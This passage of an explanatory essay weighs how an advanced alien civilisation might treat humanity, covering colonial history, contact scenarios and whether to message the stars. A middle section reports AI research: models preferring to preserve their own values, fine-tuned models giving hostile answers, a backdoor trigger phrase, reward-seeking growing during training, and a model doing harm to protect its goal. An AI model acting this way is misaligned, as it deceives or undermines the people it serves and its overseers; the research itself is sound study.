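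Sometimes the stronger society causes great harm with little fighting. Morris thinks early farmers displaced foragers mainly by having more children and changing the land. They put up fences, felled trees and diverted rivers, and the wild animals stopped coming. He estimates that only 10–20% of the DNA of people now in the British Isles comes from the population that lived there before farming. The farmers may be a better analogy for an indifferent civilisation than Columbus, because they needed nothing from the foragers except their land.

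Strong societies also sometimes leave weak ones alone. North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is home to perhaps a hundred people who reject contact with outsiders. In 1880, a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took six of them to Port Blair to study them. They quickly fell ill, two adults died, and he sent the four children back with presents. India, which now governs the island and has satellites and nuclear weapons, forbids anyone to go near it. This looks like moral progress alongside technical progress, though India gives up almost nothing by leaving the island alone. The ban also doesn't always keep people out. In 2018, an American missionary who hoped to convert the islanders paid fishermen to take him there, and the islanders killed him.

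The Spanish empire had the same trouble on a much larger scale. Its laws were more humane than the men on its frontier. In 1500, the crown ordered the return of islanders whom Columbus had sent to Spain as slaves. In 1542, it passed laws to limit the exploitation of Indigenous people. Settlers in Peru rebelled against these laws and in 1546 killed the viceroy who had come to enforce them.

### Where the analogy fails

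Hawking's comparison may be too pessimistic about motives. The Taíno were valuable to the Spanish because both were human and could eat the same food, mine the same metal and learn the same prayers. If Tarter is right, aliens would have no use for human labour. Alien germs would also be less of a worry than Spanish ones, because smallpox had adapted to human bodies over many generations and could spread directly between peoples.

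The gap in power between humans and a starfaring civilisation may be wider than the gap between the peoples of the Americas and European colonists. When the *Santa María* ran aground in December 1492, the Taíno helped the crew unload it, and later colonists often depended on local people for food. The Aztecs and the Spanish were both farming peoples with cities, armies and written records, and the Aztecs drove the Spanish out of their capital once before losing it. Humans probably could not give a starfaring civilisation much help or put up much resistance.

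The examples are also biased, because conquests leave ruins, lawsuits and chronicles, while expeditions that turn back or never set out leave very little evidence. A list of famous encounters therefore exaggerates how often powerful societies attack weaker ones, although it may be a fair guide to how powerful societies that travel in search of wealth behave.

Hawking's analogy therefore shows that superior technology doesn't guarantee good treatment. It doesn't show that bad treatment is likely, but his warning doesn't depend on that. If contact could end humanity, even a small chance of bad treatment might be reason enough to keep quiet.

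### One species and one industrial revolution

All this evidence comes from a single species. Morris thinks that people everywhere share certain concerns, such as fairness, justice and love, because of their biology, and that technology affects only the form these take. The Human Journey's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* describes them as basic human values. Foragers and farmers disagreed about what fairness required, but both cared about it. A civilisation whose members had never evolved a concern for fairness could go through the same energy transitions without becoming more or less fair.

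Human societies also copy, conquer and trade with one another, so they are not independent experiments. Several peoples invented farming separately, so the hierarchy found in so many farming societies is stronger evidence that farming favours it. But the industrial revolution began in north-western Europe and spread before any other region could industrialise independently. If industrial countries share some values, this may be because industry favours those values, or because they all learned from the same few countries. With only one industrial revolution, it is very hard to separate the two explanations, and a survey of 76 countries may provide much less information than a survey of 76 independent civilisations would.

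Wealth is also an imperfect measure of technological level. Rigoli uses income per person because it is available for many countries and rises with education, industry and scientific development. But a country can grow rich by selling oil and buy its machines from abroad. Several Gulf states have become wealthy without becoming much less religious. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into orbit even though its people were far poorer than Americans.

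Finally, human history covers only a small part of the range of technological levels in question. If about 5 million foragers lived just before farming began and each used 20 MJ a day, their total power was about 1.2 × 10⁹ watts, or 0.31 on the continuous version of Kardashev's scale. Humanity is now at 0.73, and a Type II civilisation with 10²⁶ watts would be at 2. Human attitudes to hierarchy have already reversed twice since the end of the Ice Age, and the remaining distance to Type II on this scale is about three times what humans have covered in that time.

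## What AI models show about capability and values

Historians have only one industrial revolution to study, and they can't rerun it with different people. Researchers can run similar experiments with AI models, although no model has built a civilisation. A developer can make a model more capable while training it in much the same way, or change how it behaves while leaving most of its abilities intact.

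Large language models learn in two phases, described in *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025). In *pre-training*, a network gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word or part of a word in a vast collection of books, articles and websites. In *post-training*, developers use smaller sets of examples and human feedback to make it follow instructions and behave as they want. A model's capability depends largely on how much text it has learned from and on its number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

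If values follow from capability, models should come to share certain values as they become more capable, and a little extra training that does not change a model's abilities should hardly affect its values. Researchers have tested both predictions.

These tests measure something narrower than the final goals discussed above. Ye and colleagues treat a model's "values" as regular patterns in its responses and make no claim about an inner state behind them. A model that consistently chooses honesty in tests may have honesty as a final goal, or may only have learned which answers people approve of.

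### More capable models give more similar answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, then swapped the order and asked again, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. From many such choices they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the probability that the model chooses x over y is

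P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the trend held across different families of models. The most capable models were also the most consistent. Their preferences were circular, like those of the three factions deciding what to do about Earth, in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

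Only some of the values that emerged are reassuring. Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which they gained power by force, but also to outcomes in which their own preferences were reversed, which resembles the goal preservation on Bostrom's list. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

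A similar trend appears when researchers compare models with people. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't spare everyone. The dilemmas vary nine factors, including the age of the people at risk, how many there are, and whether they are crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a model's choices, which gave nine numbers per model. The distance D between these and the nine numbers for humans measures how far the model's judgements are from the human average.

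Across 75 configurations of models, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the distance shrank with size S according to

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the distance by about 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.10), or 0.79). A thousand times as many parameters would only halve the distance, and cutting it by 90% would take a model ten billion times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50, on logarithmic scales), which leaves room for other influences. For instance, models that reason at length before answering were closer to humans, especially if they were small.

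A model whose preferences are close to the human average doesn't necessarily have good judgement. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to spare fit people over overweight people, and high-status people over low-status ones. A model that shared these preferences would score closer to the human average than one that gave every life equal weight.

AI models agree most strikingly on ordinary dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about matters such as jobs, money and marriages, into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. Each of the four options expressed a different value from a standard psychological list of ten, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models answered, and for every pair of models, the correlation between how often they chose each value was at least 0.99,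 where 1 is a perfect match. Correlations between pairs of human participants, all born and living in the United States, ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast with humans is partly an artefact. Each person answered only about 107 questions, so a value that someone really favours 10% of the time could by chance be measured at anything from about 4% to 16%. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five different wordings, so chance has almost no effect on their results. The average human profile also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which suggests that some options were simply better advice. Even so, the American and Chinese models show no sign of the differences that the World Values Survey finds between countries.

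### Shared text as an explanation

Part of the convergence may only mean that larger models answer more consistently. Suppose two small models have identical values, but noise accounts for 40% of the variation in each one's measured utilities. The correlation between their measured utilities would be about 0.6. If two larger models also had identical values but only 5% noise, the correlation would be about 0.95. Values would appear to converge strongly with size, even though they were identical within each pair. Takemoto similarly suggests that size may make models more predictable without leading them to a single system of values.

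Noise can't be the whole explanation. If the models had different underlying values, reducing the noise would have made the differences clearer, but it revealed agreement instead. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the agreement comes mainly from pre-training on overlapping data. Most developers train their models on much the same public websites and books, and larger models learn more of what is in them, including what people tend to praise and condemn. On this account, larger models converge on the values in the text for the same reason they converge on facts such as the capital of France.

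Post-training probably contributes too. Huang and colleagues give it most of the credit, since developers in both countries train their models to be helpful, polite and harmless. Developers also often train new models on the output of older ones, which spreads the same habits. It is hard to tell from finished models how much each phase contributes, because nearly all of them have been through both.

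The models might instead be discovering moral truths, but the tests provide almost no evidence for this, because models trained on the same text would probably converge whether or not moral truths exist. Shared text also explains the details better. GPT-4o's valuation of American and Japanese lives doesn't look like a moral discovery, and neither would a preference for saving people of high status.

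A better experiment would train large models on collections of text with nothing in common, such as one written by medieval monks and another by modern advertisers. If those models came to agree as they got larger, shared text couldn't explain it. The models in these studies learned from largely the same text, so we can infer little from their agreement about what models trained on other text would value.

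### Answers and actions

Moral convergence, as we defined it, requires minds to hold the same values and act on them. A questionnaire tests only whether they hold them, so several researchers have compared the values that models endorse with the choices they make.

Huang and colleagues gave the ten models a standard questionnaire about their values as well as the Reddit dilemmas. The models' results on the two correlated at only 0.32 on average. The correlation for human participants was slightly higher, at 0.41, so people show this kind of inconsistency too.

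The size of the gap between the values models state and those their choices reflect depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways, by asking which of two values mattered more and by having the model choose between actions in dilemmas. They varied whether the model could answer that the two were equal or that it depended. For the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, they also checked whether more capable models were more consistent.

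| Could the model decline to take sides? | Match between stated values and choices | Correlation of the match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| Only when stating its values | Much higher for most models | 0.58 |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Only the middle correlation is statistically significant. It disappears under either of the other two methods, so it is weak support for the claim that more capable minds act more consistently with the values they state. Allowing Meta's Llama-3.1-405B to decline to rank values in the abstract was enough to raise the match between its stated values and its actions from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

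Mazeika and colleagues face this difficulty too, because their main experiments forced models to choose. The format may have produced some of the preferences they measured, as when someone with no opinion has to tick a box. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time, so the format can't have produced their preferences entirely.

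Reasoning about values doesn't seem to close the gap between what language models say they value and how they behave. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated values with the dialogue they write in 4,941 everyday scenarios, and finds that the two still differ when the models reason explicitly about their values first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning. The hope that advanced minds will come to behave well through reflection depends on reflection changing what they do, and in these models it often changed only the reasoning they wrote before the dialogue.

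All these "actions" are text written in response to imaginary situations, so a model risks nothing by choosing to tell the truth in a dilemma.

### Changing values with a little extra training

Experiments that change a finished model provide stronger evidence against a tight link between capability and values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for code and received code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity. But about 20% of the retrained model's answers to a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, were malicious or hostile to humans. Some recommended that AIs enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious or hostile answers to the same questions.

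The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples stayed well behaved. Apparently the first model had learned something about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's program, and applied it elsewhere.

Six thousand short examples contain very little text compared with the trillions of words in pre-training, so they are unlikely to have removed much of what the model knew. Later experiments support this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, but 99% were still coherent. Coherence is a weaker test than a full set of exams,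 but a model that had lost most of its abilities would fail it. Researchers at OpenAI then found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour reversed the misalignment.

Training can also move values in a direction people would welcome. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, even in scenarios that the training hadn't covered.

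An instruction can change how a model behaves without any training, so its abilities stay the same. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, goals that it could protect only by doing something harmful. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm had separate, additive effects on its choice. The model was more willing to do the same harm when the goal was more important.

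### What longer and more varied training favours

Developers increasingly rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. They hope the model will learn to do what users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour would look the same in either case as long as the grader rewarded what users want.

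In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows the wishes of its grader or those of its users and developers. If a model adopts a programming style after researchers convince it that its grader likes that style, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore wrote artificial documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, trained the model on them, and looked at whose wishes it followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. The later versions were more likely to follow the grader's wishes.

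Reinforcement learning usually also makes a model more capable, so this experiment controls for ability less well than Betley's does. But that makes its result harder to reconcile with the view that values improve with capability, because as training went on, the model became less aligned with the people it was supposed to serve.

The effect may not be universal. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but one replication on a different model isn't enough to tell.

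Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simplified model of the same process, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start.

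A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how training on varied tasks can favour a general strategy over specialised habits. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.2. If there is only one kind of task, a habit suited to that task and the general strategy of working out what the grader wants both succeed in all 100 rounds, so whichever started stronger stays stronger. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each specialised habit succeeds in only 10, and its weight grows about sixfold. The general strategy still succeeds in all 100, and its weight grows about 83-million-fold. Even if it started a million times weaker than each habit, it would end up about 13 times stronger.

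Real training doesn't compound so neatly, and helping the user is also a strategy that works across many tasks, so varied training needn't always favour reward-seeking. But the theory suggests one way capability could be evidence about values. A machine that can handle almost anything has probably had very varied training, and if that training tends to produce reward-seekers, then broadly capable machines will tend to be reward-seekers. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would give an observer a reason to expect an advanced machine to seek reward, which is not the kind of goal optimists have in mind.

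### Knowing human morality without being moved by it

Many of these results make more sense if we separate knowing what people think is right from tending to act accordingly. A model could learn either from human text. Predicting what a person would say about a dilemma is a skill like predicting the end of a sentence, so it should improve as models grow. Takemoto's trend may be mostly an improvement in this skill.

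Huang and colleagues tested the skill directly by naming a value and telling four of the models to pick the option that best expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, including for values they rank low themselves, such as power and tradition. They understand these values well enough to recognise them in a stranger's problem, but seldom choose them. In principle, a model could also understand kindness and seldom choose it, like Dung's professor of ethics.

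In one version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues came close to building such a model. They trained it to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. Afterwards the same network, with the same knowledge of human morality, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and mostly normal answers when it was absent.

Human text still shapes how models behave. Heylighen's claim that they absorb human values along with human knowledge seems usually right. Most models are considerate most of the time, and it took deliberate or careless training to make some inconsiderate. But models acquire knowledge and values together because of how people make language models, and later training can change the values without removing the knowledge.

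### Minds with no human data behind them

An alien machine would have learned from something other than human writing, so we could use today's models as evidence about it only where the result doesn't depend on what their training text contained.

Some AI systems do learn without human data, but they too are poor tests of moral convergence. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, could hardly have acquired any concern for others, because those games contain nobody to be concerned about. These systems are more useful as evidence about goals. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had kept its ability but learned a different goal from the one its makers intended, even though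 it had not been trained on human text.

A direct test of moral convergence would need a mind with broad intelligence, experience of other creatures that can be helped or harmed, and no human values in its training. Nobody has built one. Language models have broad intelligence but learned it from humans, while systems like AlphaZero learned little from humans but know almost nothing about the world. A language model far more capable than those in these studies would have the same problem, because it would still have learned from humans.

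The process by which models acquire values is more likely to carry over to other civilisations than the values themselves. If a civilisation trained its machines on its own records, we might expect the machines to know its morality well, follow it by default, and agree closely with one another. Another civilisation's machines could be just as uniform and hold quite different values. An observer who surveyed a thousand machines from one of these civilisations would be impressed by their agreement, and could easily mistake one culture's opinions for those of every advanced mind.

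If such machines had recorded a century of our broadcasts, they could probably learn to predict human moral judgements too. They might predict them better than we can, and might use that knowledge to help us, bargain with us, or work out how to deceive us.

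## How contact could go: benevolent, indifferent and hostile civilisations

Nobody knows how an advanced civilisation would treat us, so some researchers use *scenario analysis*. They prepare for an event by describing the different ways it could unfold and working out what each would mean, without predicting which will happen. Baum and colleagues applied the method to extraterrestrials in 2011 because they thought earlier writers tended to settle on a single scenario that matched their own hopes or fears. They expected people who had thought through many scenarios to respond better if contact happened.

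### Possibilities without probabilities

Baum and colleagues sort contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and divide harm into intended and unintended. They count any effect that extraterrestrials have on us as contact, even if we only overhear a signal. Since learning that we are not alone would itself be a benefit, contact can be neutral only if we never notice the aliens or if they cause enough trouble to cancel out that benefit. An example of the second case is the film *District 9* (2009), in which humans have to house a stranded alien crew in a refugee camp.

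Any of the three attitudes can lead to any of the three outcomes. Most of the examples in this table come from their paper:

| Attitude | Beneficial outcome | Neutral outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | It tells us how to avoid a technological catastrophe | It hides so as not to disturb us | It brings a disease that it didn't know could infect us |
| Indifferent | We overhear its broadcasts | It passes through the solar system unnoticed | It crushes people while manoeuvring |
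| Hostile | It attacks, fails and leaves machines for us to study | It is too far away to reach us | It destroys us before we can become a threat |

Harmful scenarios take up much of the paper, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the writer divides them. An alien disease could infect people, livestock or crops, but listing these separately would not make an epidemic more probable. Extra detail can mislead, because it makes a scenario more vivid while adding details that could be wrong.

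According to *SETI in 2022* (2024), Caballero used humanity's history of warfare to estimate how common hostile civilisations are in the galaxy, and Taylor published a rebuttal criticising the method. Human wars seem a poor basis for such an estimate, because most were between neighbours who wanted the same land and could easily reach each other.

### Help, curiosity and the zoo hypothesis

An altruistic civilisation might send advice. Baum and colleagues suggest it could help with hunger and disease, but they doubt its knowledge would be as useful for our social problems, since physics is probably the same everywhere but societies differ. Borisenko imagines a first message containing statistics on how young civilisations typically fail within a century of contact. Helping would also serve the senders' own interests if, as Borisenko thinks, a young civilisation left alone might turn hostile.

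Help from aliens could also harm us. Baum and colleagues point out that small, isolated societies on Earth have often collapsed after contact with industrial ones, and that even friendly aliens could demoralise us by making our achievements seem pointless. A civilisation that wanted to prevent this might reveal itself very gradually, or not at all.

The *zoo hypothesis*, proposed by the astronomer John Ball in 1973, uses this idea to explain why we see no aliens. It holds that they know about us but deliberately keep away, much as wardens leave the animals in a nature reserve undisturbed. They might be waiting for us to reach some standard, such as faster spacecraft, international unity or a sustainable way of life. The American public seems to find something like this plausible. In YouGov's *UFOs and Space Exploration* (2025), a November poll of 1,114 US adult citizens, 66% thought it likely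 that aliens would want to stay hidden from humans.

The usual objection is that everyone would have to obey the rule. If 100 independent groups could reach us and each had a 1% chance of ever breaking it, the chance that none of them did would be about 37%. With 1,000 groups, it would be 0.004%. A civilisation with a head start of millions of years could avoid this problem by enforcing the rule on everyone who came later. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible if there is one dominant power, or if advanced civilisations come to share the same values, which is disputed.

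Non-interference need not be kind, either. Ball also considered a "laboratory" version, in which Earth is the site of an experiment. Borisenko thinks an old civilisation would keep to political systems it knew were safe, so it could learn about riskier ones only from young civilisations. It would leave some planets free for them to evolve on, and might delay contact to avoid spoiling the results. Such a civilisation could watch a plague or a nuclear war without intervening. The people on the planet would see no sign of their observers, whether those observers respected their independence or wanted clean data, at least until the people needed help.

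### Being ignored, unrecognised or in the way

Indifferent visitors might have no interest in us. Baum and colleagues compare them to a scuba diver who photographs a sea anemone and swims on. If so, the outcome would depend little on how intelligent they were or how well we behaved.

Aliens might even study Earth closely without noticing that anyone intelligent lives here. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, argue that a greater intelligence need not include ours as an earlier stage. They think our kind of intelligence evolved to make up for humans being born defenceless. A species that solved the same problems in other ways might have a very different kind of intelligence, and might not recognise our cities, equations or radio signals as the work of intelligent beings.

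A civilisation that can navigate between stars would need some way of telling natural objects from artificial ones, if only to find its own equipment, so it seems unlikely to mistake ours for natural ones. But the argument doesn't depend on such a mistake. People can see that beavers build dams without regarding beavers as intelligent in the sense that matters for rights or treaties, and aliens might take a similar view of our power stations.

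Szocik and Abylkasymova expect a civilisation that didn't recognise our intelligence to be morally indifferent to us, and think we might be safer with it than with one that did. It would have no reason to fear us as rivals, so it would lack the dark forest's motive for attack. It might also protect life in general, as our space agencies try not to contaminate Mars, and so be benevolent without knowing that we can think. But if it thought that only intelligent beings mattered, its landing craft might kill people as casually as we step on insects. It might even sterilise the planet to stop intelligence from evolving here. Whether we would be safer with it would therefore depend on what else it valued.

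An indifferent civilisation may also want the space we occupy. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, aliens demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. They follow correct planning procedures and bear humanity no particular grudge.

### Greed, fear and impartial concern

Greed is the most familiar motive for an invasion, but probably one of the weaker ones. George Michael notes in eSkeptic (2011) that hydrogen for fuel is among the most common elements in the universe, and that minerals are easier to mine on planets where nobody fights back. He adds that a species that needed living space could make a nearer planet habitable.

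These arguments apply to goods available elsewhere, so they don't rule out a desire for something found only on Earth. Baum and colleagues mention missionaries who want converts, and repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark to Sagan that people keep sea lions in captivity partly because the animals can balance a ball on their noses. Humans might likewise have some talent that we take for granted but that aliens would value highly.

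A civilisation might attack Earth out of fear even if Earth had nothing it wanted. Michael's article cites the cosmologist Edward Harrison, who argued that a species which had overcome its own destructiveness might see an expanding species as a virus and destroy it early. This idea is awkward for believers in the survival filter, because the attackers would have passed through it. The physicist Gerard O'Neill took comfort in Earth not having been attacked yet. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only people whose planet hasn't been destroyed can make that observation. Our radio signals have also been travelling for little more than a century, so they have reached only a tiny part of the galaxy.

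The third motive is an ethic that doesn't favour anyone. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation *universalist* if it values the same things equally wherever they occur. Suppose it values every civilisation equally and thinks we have a 10% chance of one day destroying 20 others. If it left us alone, two civilisations would be lost on average, but if it destroyed us, only one would be. It would have a reason to strike soon, because we'd be harder to destroy once we had spread. A selfish civilisation too far away for us to threaten wouldn't have this reason to attack.

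This civilisation gives our interests positive weight but still aims to remove us, so it is benevolent by one part of our definition and hostile by another. However, the calculation leaves out its other options, since anyone able to destroy us from another star could probably also warn us or confine us to our own solar system. A universalist would prefer either if it worked. Baum and colleagues accept that such a civilisation would ideally want us to change our ways. The danger is greatest if it doubts that we can change and finds containment unreliable.

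### One planet and three final goals

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might take planets apart to build a vast swarm of solar collectors around its star. Suppose one arrives here and starts on Earth. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which a Type II civilisation with 10²⁶ watts could supply in about 26 days. It might have any of these final goals:

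- **Paperclips.** It wants to make as many as possible.
- **Knowledge.** It wants to power computers that will reconstruct the history of the universe.
- **Family.** It loves its descendants and wants to give them comfortable homes.

Because of instrumental convergence, all three civilisations would build much the same mines and collectors, at least at first. If they give no weight to human interests, everyone on Earth dies at the same stage of the work in each case. The second civilisation's curiosity and the third's devotion to its children would not help us, though we might admire both.

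Suppose the civilisation, whichever it is, would give up 1% of its project to keep us alive. Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets, so if any kind of matter will do, the civilisation would leave Earth alone and take the rest. It would also have to leave a gap in its solar collectors for our sunlight, but Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

If the project needs rock and metal that the builders can't extract from the giant planets, sparing Earth means giving up far more of the material, because Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. Builders willing to give up 1% of the project for our sake would no longer spare the planet. They could still save us by moving us into habitats, though we would lose Earth and most other species. Habitats using 10,000 tonnes of material for each of 8 billion humans would need about one part in 75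 million of Earth's mass.

So it makes no difference to the victims whether a civilisation's final goal is paperclips, knowledge or family, but a very small change in the weight it gives their interests can decide whether they survive. A small weight is enough only when the civilisation gives up little by sparing them. As in the example of the happy minds running on 20 watts each, an impartial civilisation could give our interests full weight and still decide that something else mattered more.

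The motive would matter more to anyone trying to negotiate. The knowledge seekers might postpone the demolition if we could show them that they could still learn something from life on Earth, but only until they had recorded what they wanted. The paperclip makers might accept an offer of more steel, if we had any that they couldn't take from us. A civilisation that wanted our deaths as an end in itself would refuse to build the habitats even if doing so used none of its resources.

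### Whether to send messages to the stars

Humans have already sent several messages to possible listeners, a practice usually called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, dates the first transmission to 1962, when one was sent to Venus. The Arecibo message of 1974 went towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so a reply could take 50,000 years. Other messages have had closer targets. *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* (Williams, 2026) describes one that two Japanese astronomers sent to the star Altair in 1983 for the 15th anniversary of the comics magazine *Weekly Shonen Jump*. It explained arithmetic, DNA and human evolution, and ended by proposing a toast, with the chemical formula for alcohol. Altair is 16.7 light years away, so a prompt reply would have arrived by about the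 start of 2017.

Advocates of messaging usually assume that anyone who answers will be friendly, or at least harmless. The best known is Vakoch, who according to BBC Science Focus' *Should we be signalling our existence to alien life?* worked at SETI for 16 years before founding METI. He argues that any civilisation that answers will be old, and suggests that others may not want to transmit until we do. If every civilisation followed the advice to listen quietly, nobody would hear anything. The zoo hypothesis gives his side another argument, since civilisations watching us might be waiting for a deliberate message as a sign of maturity.

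Opponents of messaging don't need to believe that most aliens are hostile. The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Michael quotes, compared the Arecibo message to an Inca emperor describing his wealth to gold-hungry Spaniards, and Hawking gave a similar warning about Columbus. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* objects that the hope of peaceful aliens comes from our experience on one planet, where resources are limited and cooperation is often beneficial. Borisenko, by contrast, argues that scarcity makes creatures on Earth hostile. Scarcity seems to have encouraged both cooperation and conflict here, so it's difficult to predict how a civilisation without it would behave.

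Both sides can accept the same rough rule. Let b be the chance that a message brings help we wouldn't otherwise get, and B the value of that help. Let h be the chance that it brings harm we would otherwise avoid, and L the loss. Sending the message is then worthwhile if

bB > hL.

If the help would save humanity from extinction and the harm would cause it, B and L are about equal, so the choice depends on whether b, the chance of help, is larger than h, the chance of harm. Nobody knows either probability, but a one-in-a-million chance of rescue, for example, would justify a one-in-two-million chance of destruction.

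Sending a message to other stars changes little if its recipients already know about us. Baum and colleagues note that anyone within about 100 light years could have picked up our earliest radio broadcasts, and that those within 50 could have watched our television. But this leakage spreads in all directions, while a message concentrates its power on chosen stars, so a civilisation would need much better equipment to detect the leakage than to detect a message. The civilisations with the best equipment are probably the most dangerous, and they are also the most likely to know about us already, so a message may add less risk than it seems to. A less advanced civilisation that learned of us only through the message would be less able to hurt us, though it might tell others about us.

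Whatever anyone's motives, silence has the advantage that we can break it later, whereas we can't recall a message. This favours waiting if we expect to learn more about who is out there. The case for waiting is weaker if we might destroy ourselves in the meantime and a message could bring advice in time. Even from a civilisation 30 light years away, advice would arrive at least 60 years after we sent the message.

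Recommendations differ mainly in how they deal with this ignorance:

- Borisenko would look for a friendly civilisation's beacon first and answer only after finding it. The beacon would be a laser that might shine at us for a day or so every ten years, and a telescope with a mirror about 24 centimetres across could detect it from 50 light years. This avoids attracting strangers, but Borisenko admits that even 1,000 years of finding nothing wouldn't rule such civilisations out.
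- Baum and colleagues want a formal risk analysis before anyone decides whether to transmit. Until we know more, they would limit first messages to simple mathematics, because a malicious listener could use details of our biology to design a weapon. They would also avoid making humanity look like a fast-growing species, and note that a civilisation could see our greenhouse gases from its own planet.
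- Szocik and Abylkasymova advise us never to let such a civilisation detect us, even though they think it would probably be indifferent. Since it couldn't recognise us as intelligent, we would have no way to ask it to be careful.
- *Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects* (2025) considers an alien craft that is close enough to observe us. An unprompted message might look like curiosity, a call for help, arrogance or naivety, so the paper would reserve messages for threats to our existence. The difficulty with this policy is that any message we did send would tell the craft's owners that we were frightened.

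Not everyone follows such cautious advice. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024) proposes a successor to the 1974 broadcast that would include a human figure, our average height and the size of our population. It also says its designers took inspiration from both sides, and that anyone making contact should be extremely cautious.

### What the public wants, and who decides

In a June poll by CBS News (2026), 63% of US adults said they believed there was intelligent life on other planets. People are much less sure what it would be like. Americans were about as divided over aliens' intentions in YouGov's November 2025 poll as in the April 2026 poll. But more expected a visit to have a negative effect on human civilisation (29%) than a positive one (14%). Respondents may have been thinking of accidental harm, since 55% thought aliens were likely to bring new diseases and 43% thought they were likely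 to harm people unintentionally.

In *Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Anton, Bohlander and Elliott, 2025), 47.8% of the 6,515 people who completed a questionnaire in 2024 agreed that humans should try to contact extraterrestrials even if this revealed Earth's location, and 35.1% disagreed. The sample was not representative, since three quarters of the respondents were men and more than half came from Germany. Sixty per cent believed that aliens had already visited Earth, compared with 47% in YouGov's American poll, and people who believe this have little reason to worry about revealing where we are. Support among the general public could therefore be lower.

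The same respondents had clearer views on who should decide whether to send a first message. They could choose more than one option, and 72.6% chose scientific associations, 61.3% a global referendum and 45.9% international organisations such as the UN. Only 21.1% chose individual scientists and 16.0% companies. *The Search for Technosignatures* makes the related objection that senders act without the consent of most people and can't take responsibility for consequences that may come hundreds or thousands of years later. No policy currently limits such transmissions, so small groups can still send them, as two astronomers and a comics magazine have done.
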